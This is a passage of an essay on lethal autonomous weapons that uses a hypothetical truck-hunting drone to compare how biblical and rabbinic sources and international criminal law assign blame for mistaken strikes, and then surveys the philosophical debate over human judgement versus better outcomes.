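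One clause of the draft requires a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". According to Sari, this could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment but may leave parts of it to the machine, or that a person must make the whole assessment. Under the first reading, an army could send out the truck hunter if an officer had approved its target profile and area and had good grounds to trust its checks. Under the second, the officer would have to assess the legality of every strike in advance, as the ICRC demands, or choose each truck himself, in which case the drone would no longer be an autonomous weapon. The draft doesn't say which tasks an army may delegate, and Sari thinks the requirement will remain an "empty shell" until states decide.

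## Who has killed when the weapon is wrong: murder, accident or act of war

Suppose the truck-hunting drone strikes the families' truck and kills everyone in it. An officer launched the drone to destroy army supply trucks. A programmer at an arms company had written its target profile a year earlier, and a government had approved it for roads like this one. None of them wanted to kill the families.

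Numbers 35 separates murder from accident by the killer's enmity, the object he used and whether he lay in wait. The drone circled over the road and struck with an explosive that was certain to kill, but it had no enmity, and its makers' design limited how careful it could be. A judge applying those tests would have to apply them to the people who made and used the drone.

The judge would also have to decide whether the wartime exemption from homicide law covers these deaths. Some rabbis extend it to bystanders whom an army kills by mistake, and on that view no one has committed murder. If killing a non-combatant is still murder in war, the judge needs rules for people who cause a death indirectly. Four other biblical passages deal with such deaths, but they apply only by analogy to a weapon that finds its own targets.

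### Uriah and the sword of the Ammonites

In 2 Samuel 11, King David makes Bathsheba pregnant while her husband, Uriah, is away fighting the Ammonites. David brings Uriah back to Jerusalem, hoping he will sleep with his wife and take the child for his own, but Uriah won't go home while the army is in the field. David then sends him back with a letter telling Joab, the army's commander, to put Uriah where the fighting is fiercest and pull the other troops away. Joab posts him opposite strong defenders, who kill him and several other soldiers. David tells Joab not to be troubled, because the sword devours one man as well as another.

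The prophet Nathan tells David that he has killed Uriah "with the sword of the Ammonites" (2 Samuel 12:9). An enemy struck the blow in a real battle, at a spot Joab chose, but Nathan charges only David. *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Berman, 2020) cites a reading by Moshe Halbertal and Stephen Holmes, who think David's remark about the sword shows how rulers distance themselves from a killing by acting through a chain of agents. Berman himself concludes that being far from the battlefield doesn't excuse someone from responsibility for events he set in motion.

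An officer who sends out a drone because he knows it will hit a civilian he wants dead is in David's position. The officer who launched the truck hunter didn't want the families to die, so their deaths are more like those of the soldiers who fell beside Uriah. David had no wish to kill those soldiers but accepted their deaths, and Nathan doesn't mention them when he accuses David. The story is therefore good authority for blaming someone who uses others to commit a murder, but very weak authority on deaths he merely accepted.

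### The goring ox and the unfenced roof

Under Exodus 21:28–29, if an ox gores someone to death, the community must stone the ox, but its owner goes free. If the ox has gored before and the owner ignored a warning to pen it in, he must die too, although the next verse lets him pay a ransom instead. An officer who sends a drone out over farm traffic after it has already hit farm trucks is much like that owner, and he is guilty even though he wishes nobody any harm.

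The leniency for a first attack suits weapons poorly, because people build weapons to attack, whereas an ox mostly pulls a plough and its owner has no reason to expect it to kill. The Mishnah, a rabbinic law code from about 200 CE, spares an ox that kills a man in an arena, because people made it gore. This ruling does not clear the people who goaded it. Maimonides ruled that a dangerous ox regains a clean record when it changes owners. An army that treated each updated weapon as a new ox could claim the leniency for a first attack after every software update.

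Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet round its flat roof, so as not to bring bloodguilt on the house if someone falls. The builder breaks this law by leaving the roof open, even if nobody falls. Maimonides specified that the parapet must be at least ten handbreadths high and strong enough to lean on.

The law requiring a parapet around a roof is probably the best biblical model for a programmer, who works long before the death and never meets the victim. For a weapon that hunts trucks, the equivalent might be a boundary it can't cross, a timer that disables it and a way to call it off. Unlike a parapet, which protects everyone on the roof, the boundary would do nothing for civilians within the weapon's permitted area.

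The Talmud also derives from this verse a ban on keeping a vicious dog or a rickety ladder at home. Aryeh Klapper, a rabbi writing about remotely piloted drones in Tablet, makes a similar argument from the rabbinic practice of putting "fences" around temptation. He sees no Jewish objection to killing from a distance as such, but thinks there is a strong Jewish case for regulating weapons that leaders will be tempted to misuse.

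### A body in open country

Deuteronomy 21:1–9 deals with a murder victim whose killer is unknown. Elders and judges measure the distance to the surrounding towns. The elders of the nearest one break a heifer's neck beside a stream, wash their hands over it, declare that they neither shed this blood nor saw it done, and ask God to forgive the people.

The Mishnah asks whether anyone really suspected the elders of murder. It answers that their denial means they did not send the victim away without food or an escort. The ceremony makes a public body investigate and answer for the death without finding it guilty, and a court still tries the killer if he turns up later.

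A government that can't establish whose mistake killed the families might owe them something similar, starting with a public investigation. But it couldn't honestly repeat the elders' words, since its own drone shed the blood. The Mishnah also omits the ceremony if the body lies near a frontier, presumably because the killers were likely foreigners, so the rabbis did not design it for deaths in war.

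The table applies each passage to the officer, the programmer and the government.

| Passage | Commander | Programmer | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uriah | Guilty of murder if he used the drone to kill someone he wanted dead | If he knew of the plan, like Joab, whom Nathan does not charge | A ruler can't hide behind those who carried out his plan |
| Goring ox | Guilty if he knew of earlier mistakes and didn't restrain the drone | Should pass on known faults, or the owner gets no warning | Guilty as owner if it knew of the mistakes and kept the drone in use |
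| Parapet | Guilty if he switched off a safeguard | Guilty if he left out a safeguard against a foreseeable death | Should refuse to buy a weapon without safeguards |
| Unsolved killing | Should account for what he ordered | Should explain what the software did | Should investigate and answer in public, even if it can't name a culprit |

### An agent that cannot refuse

Rabbinic law usually treats an agent's act as the act of the person who sent him. A man who sends a friend to buy a lamb has himself bought it. The rule does not apply to wrongdoing, under the principle that there is "no agency for transgression". *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) gives the example of a man who tells someone to fetch him an ox from a neighbour's barn. The person who takes the ox is liable for the theft. The Talmud's reason is that a person given conflicting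 orders by a master and a student should obey the master, and here the master is God. The sender is still morally guilty of leading someone else into sin.

Nevins argues that the officer cannot use this rule to blame the drone. He draws two limits on the rule from a Talmudic debate about whether a courtyard can act as its owner's agent, a question that arises because a person can acquire an ownerless object that lands in his yard. Ravina says the rule protects a sender only if the law also binds the agent. Rav Sama says it does so only if the agent could have chosen not to act. A courtyard fails both tests, and so does a drone. Nevins says that whipping a driverless car for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat, and concludes that liability stays with a person.

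Berman argues that a soldier is a moral agent partly because he can refuse an order. In Berman's example, King Saul suspects the priests of Nob of helping David and orders his guards to kill them (1 Samuel 22). The guards refuse, so Saul turns to Doeg, who kills 85 priests. Berman doubts that any army would or could build the ability to refuse into a weapon. Arkin's ethical governor can block a strike, but its owners choose the constraints and can remove them.

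The rule about agents therefore gives the officer no defence. It's less clear that a rabbinic court could convict him of murder. In a passage that Berman cites, the Talmud first rules that an agent sent to kill is liable and the sender is exempt. Shammai disagrees, relying on Nathan's words to David. The Talmud then defends the first view by reading the same verse to mean that David was no more punishable for Uriah's death than for the death of anyone else the Ammonites killed.

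In a case closer to the drone, Maimonides writes that someone who ties a man up in front of a lion has shed blood and deserves death at God's hands. A king may execute him, but a court may not, even though the lion, like the drone, can't refuse to kill.

Responsibility also depends on how directly an act causes death. Nevins explains that an archer is fully responsible for his arrow after it leaves the bow. Someone who ties up a victim in the path of rushing water is a murderer if the water strikes the victim directly, but perhaps not if it reaches him by a longer route. A missile that an officer aims at a particular truck resembles the arrow, while a drone that searches for an hour is more like the water that takes the longer route.

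In an article that Nevins discusses, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka apply similar reasoning to driverless cars and conclude that users are not liable for accidents they couldn't have expected. That may be fair to a passenger, but applied to weapons, it would reward an army for giving up control. Nevins quotes Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, who feared that a clever thief could use indirect technology to commit a perfect crime and called on leading rabbis to close this loophole.

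### What makes a mistaken strike a war crime

International criminal law also requires a guilty person, and its standard is harder to meet than that of the law of the ox. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians. Under Article 30, someone intends a result if he means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read this to mean virtual certainty. Under Article 32, an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent.

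Other courts have required less. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, Dragomir Milošević's predecessor as commander of the siege of Sarajevo, and held that someone who attacks civilians recklessly does so "wilfully". Recklessness here means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Carelessness is not enough under either test.

In an earlier example, a drone searching a road for a day had a 21% chance that a civilian truck matching its target profile would enter the area. An officer who knows this and launches anyway takes a serious risk, but he isn't close to certain that civilians will die. If headquarters orders the same mission every day for thirty days, the chance that at least one such truck will enter during that time is 1 − e^(−7.2), or more than 99.9%. No officer who launches for a single day has the knowledge that the Rome Statute requires, but the person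 who planned all thirty missions might. The defence would still say that the army directed its attacks at supply trucks, and that hitting civilians was a mistake.

The next table judges the officer under both bodies of law, assuming that the Hebrew exemption for war doesn't protect him.

| The officer's state of mind | Hebrew sources | International criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted the families dead | Murder, as with Uriah, though a rabbinic court might not execute him | War crime |
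| He was virtually certain that the drone would hit them | No clear ruling; closest to the soldiers who died beside Uriah | Probably a war crime |
| He knew that the drone had made such mistakes before | Guilty, like the owner who ignored the warning | War crime if recklessness is enough; probably not under the Rome Statute |
| He should have seen the danger but didn't | Perhaps bloodguilt, as with the unfenced roof | Not a war crime, though his own army might punish him |
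| He could not have known | Accident | No crime |

The programmer is even harder to convict. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime is normally guilty only if they meant to make it easier to commit. A programmer who writes a careless profile in peacetime has no such purpose.

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their troops commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies if a commander had effective control of the troops, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, but the rule still requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone can't form the intent that makes a strike criminal. The rule would cover an officer who ignored it when his operators deliberately used drones to attack refugees.

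States could write a similar rule for machines, under which a commander would be guilty if he kept using a weapon that he should have known was killing civilians. That would be stricter than the law of the ox, which requires an actual warning.

State responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty person. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a war is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and owes compensation if it breaks the treaty. Soldiers launched the drone, so its strike is the state's act. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was an ordinary civilian one, Russia is responsible for the attack whether a person or software chose the propane tanks as the target.

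The state can still argue that it took every feasible precaution and so broke no rule. It can also compensate victims' families without admitting legal liability. The United States did this in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed in the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would cause deaths for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Modern Diplomacy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* sets out his argument by elimination. The programmers were told to build a machine that learns from experience, so they couldn't have foreseen everything it would do. The commander can't be blamed when the weapon departs from his orders, and the machine can't be responsible. Sparrow thinks soldiers may fight only if somebody can answer for the deaths they cause, so he concludes that using these weapons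 is wrong.

The truck hunter doesn't fall into this gap. It doesn't learn after launch, and it did what it was programmed to do. People decided that a truck's shape was good enough evidence of military use, and another person sent the drone to a road where that wasn't true. Sparrow's argument is much stronger against a weapon whose behaviour changes in ways that no tester has seen. Even then, a commander who launches a weapon he can't predict has chosen to take that risk, and a court could punish him for it.

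Modern Diplomacy also summarises a reply by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers design a bridge to withstand set loads and weather, and they accept that something worse might destroy it, because a bridge that could never fail would cost too much. If it collapses within those limits, the blame falls on an engineer who used poor materials, an inspector who missed them, or a driver whose lorry was too heavy, but nobody is to blame if it collapses in a storm that comes once in 300 years. Simpson and Müller want regulators to set a similar tolerance for failure on each mission an autonomous weapon undertakes.

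This would help with the truck hunter, because somebody would have to write down how many civilian trucks it may hit and on what kinds of road. But an enemy, unlike a storm that hits a bridge, can look for the weapon's rare failures and cause them on purpose. And people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while civilians on the enemy's side bear the weapon's risks without having agreed to them. Simpson and Müller recognise this difference and say that using the weapon is wrong if it puts those civilians in more danger than soldiers would, however many of the attacker's own troops it saves.

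The Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman denies both that these weapons must produce deaths for which nobody is accountable and that someone must answer for every death in war. The second point sounds harsh, but armies already behave as if he were right. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody, although people had made every decision. A lack of accountability is therefore not unique to autonomous weapons. But this is a weak defence of them, since many people thought the outcome in Kabul was wrong.

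Shlomo Brody, a rabbi who writes on Jewish military ethics, suggests in Sapir that states could agree to hold the last human decision-maker responsible. Every case would then have a defendant, but it might often be the wrong person, because a junior officer who pressed the launch button would be held responsible for a profile that a company wrote and a general approved. Nevins's idea of spreading liability among those who design, make, sell and use a machine would be fairer but harder to apply in a criminal trial.

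### The right result or a person who judges

Some objections to these weapons would remain even if someone could be blamed for a wrongful killing. Leveringhaus (2022) discusses three main ethical arguments against them: that they create a responsibility gap, that killing by machine violates human dignity, and that it replaces human agency with an artificial kind.

According to the dignity argument, a machine can't recognise a person as a person, so it treats its victim as an object. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that people who want a ban on this ground need to find something that is true of all autonomous weapons and of no other weapons, and that always violates dignity. Killing without looking at the victim isn't unique to autonomous weapons, because gunners often can't see whom their shells will kill. The argument might still explain what is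 wrong with both autonomous weapons and artillery, but then it would count against much of modern war.

Mois Navon, the rabbi who wrote *The Morality of War*, has also worked as an AI computer engineer for 35 years, according to AI and Faith's *Autonomous Weapons and Battlefield Dignity*. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing* (2025), he accepts that letting a machine kill treats people as objects. But he argues from Jewish legal sources that preserving life and social harmony matters more than dignity, so concern about dignity need not stop armies or police from using such weapons. His argument depends on the weapons preserving life, and a police drone that misidentified a bystander as a gunman and killed him would take a life as well as violate his dignity.

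Nevins and Berman take the opposite view, though both allow for machines that defend against missiles. Nevins's ruling, which a committee of American Conservative rabbis approved by 18 votes to none, forbids letting autonomous weapons use lethal force against people without human direction. He fears that commanders would otherwise use them with no prospect of answering for the results. He also relies on the law of the pursuer's limits on force. Berman, who doesn't claim to issue a ruling, suggests that at least two soldiers be present whenever an army sends out an attack drone, so that no one can kill alone with a click. His deeper objection is that ethical judgement can't be reduced to an algorithm, because it depends on relationships and on having a body that can suffer.

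Brody's argument doesn't depend on machines making worse decisions. In September 2003, Israeli intelligence learned that the leaders of Hamas were meeting in a block of flats in Gaza. A bomb big enough to destroy the building would probably have killed dozens of civilians. Avi Dichter, the head of the security service, thought those deaths would be proportionate, but Moshe Yaalon, the army's chief of staff, disagreed, and Prime Minister Ariel Sharon called off the bombing. A smaller missile destroyed the third floor, but the meeting was on the first floor and everyone escaped.

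Brody thinks there were sound arguments on both sides. He cares that Dichter and Yaalon had to weigh competing values, explain their choice and live with it. A machine might choose as well as they did, but it could not explain its choice in moral terms. He is less worried about driverless cars, because drivers hardly deliberate in the second before a crash. By the same reasoning, he should be less worried about a weapon that replaces a frightened soldier's reflex in a firefight. His argument is strongest for planned strikes like the one in 2003.

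Statman and others reply that civilians need above all to survive the weapon. The Israeli lawyer Yuval Shany, cited in Modern Diplomacy, argues that using autonomous weapons might become a moral duty if they came to follow distinction and proportionality better than soldiers do. Simpson and Müller agree that it could become one if the weapons greatly reduced the danger to civilians. Nevins acknowledges that this reasoning could make such machines "arguably mandatory" but still insists on a human decision.

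Governments are divided along similar lines. Gal reports in *Normative Consequences of Operating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that in 2021 a French defence ministry ethics committee called fully autonomous weapons ethically unacceptable, partly because they don't fit into a chain of command. Israel told the UN that such weapons might obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers.

Better test results would not settle this disagreement. If trials proved beyond doubt that a weapon kills half as many civilians by mistake as human soldiers do, Shany's argument would favour using it, but Brody would still want a person to decide. For Brody, a killing is lawful partly because somebody judged it and can answer for it. For Statman, that judgment matters mostly because it has usually been the best way to spare the innocent.

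The families on the truck would have good reason to prefer the safer weapon, and it's hard to tell them that some of them must die so that an officer can keep exercising his conscience. But a trial counts mistakes made under lawful orders, so it wouldn't measure refusals of unlawful ones, such as the refusal by Saul's guards. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, adds that soldiers learn military virtues by practising them, and predicts that they will lose these virtues as machines take over. So part of the case for human judgement is also about results, and Statman's side has to answer it.

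Brody's side also has a difficulty, because a person can approve a strike without judging it, as in the 20-second checks an officer described for Lavender. If a lawful killing needs someone who weighs it and can explain it afterwards, those strikes do not meet that requirement either.
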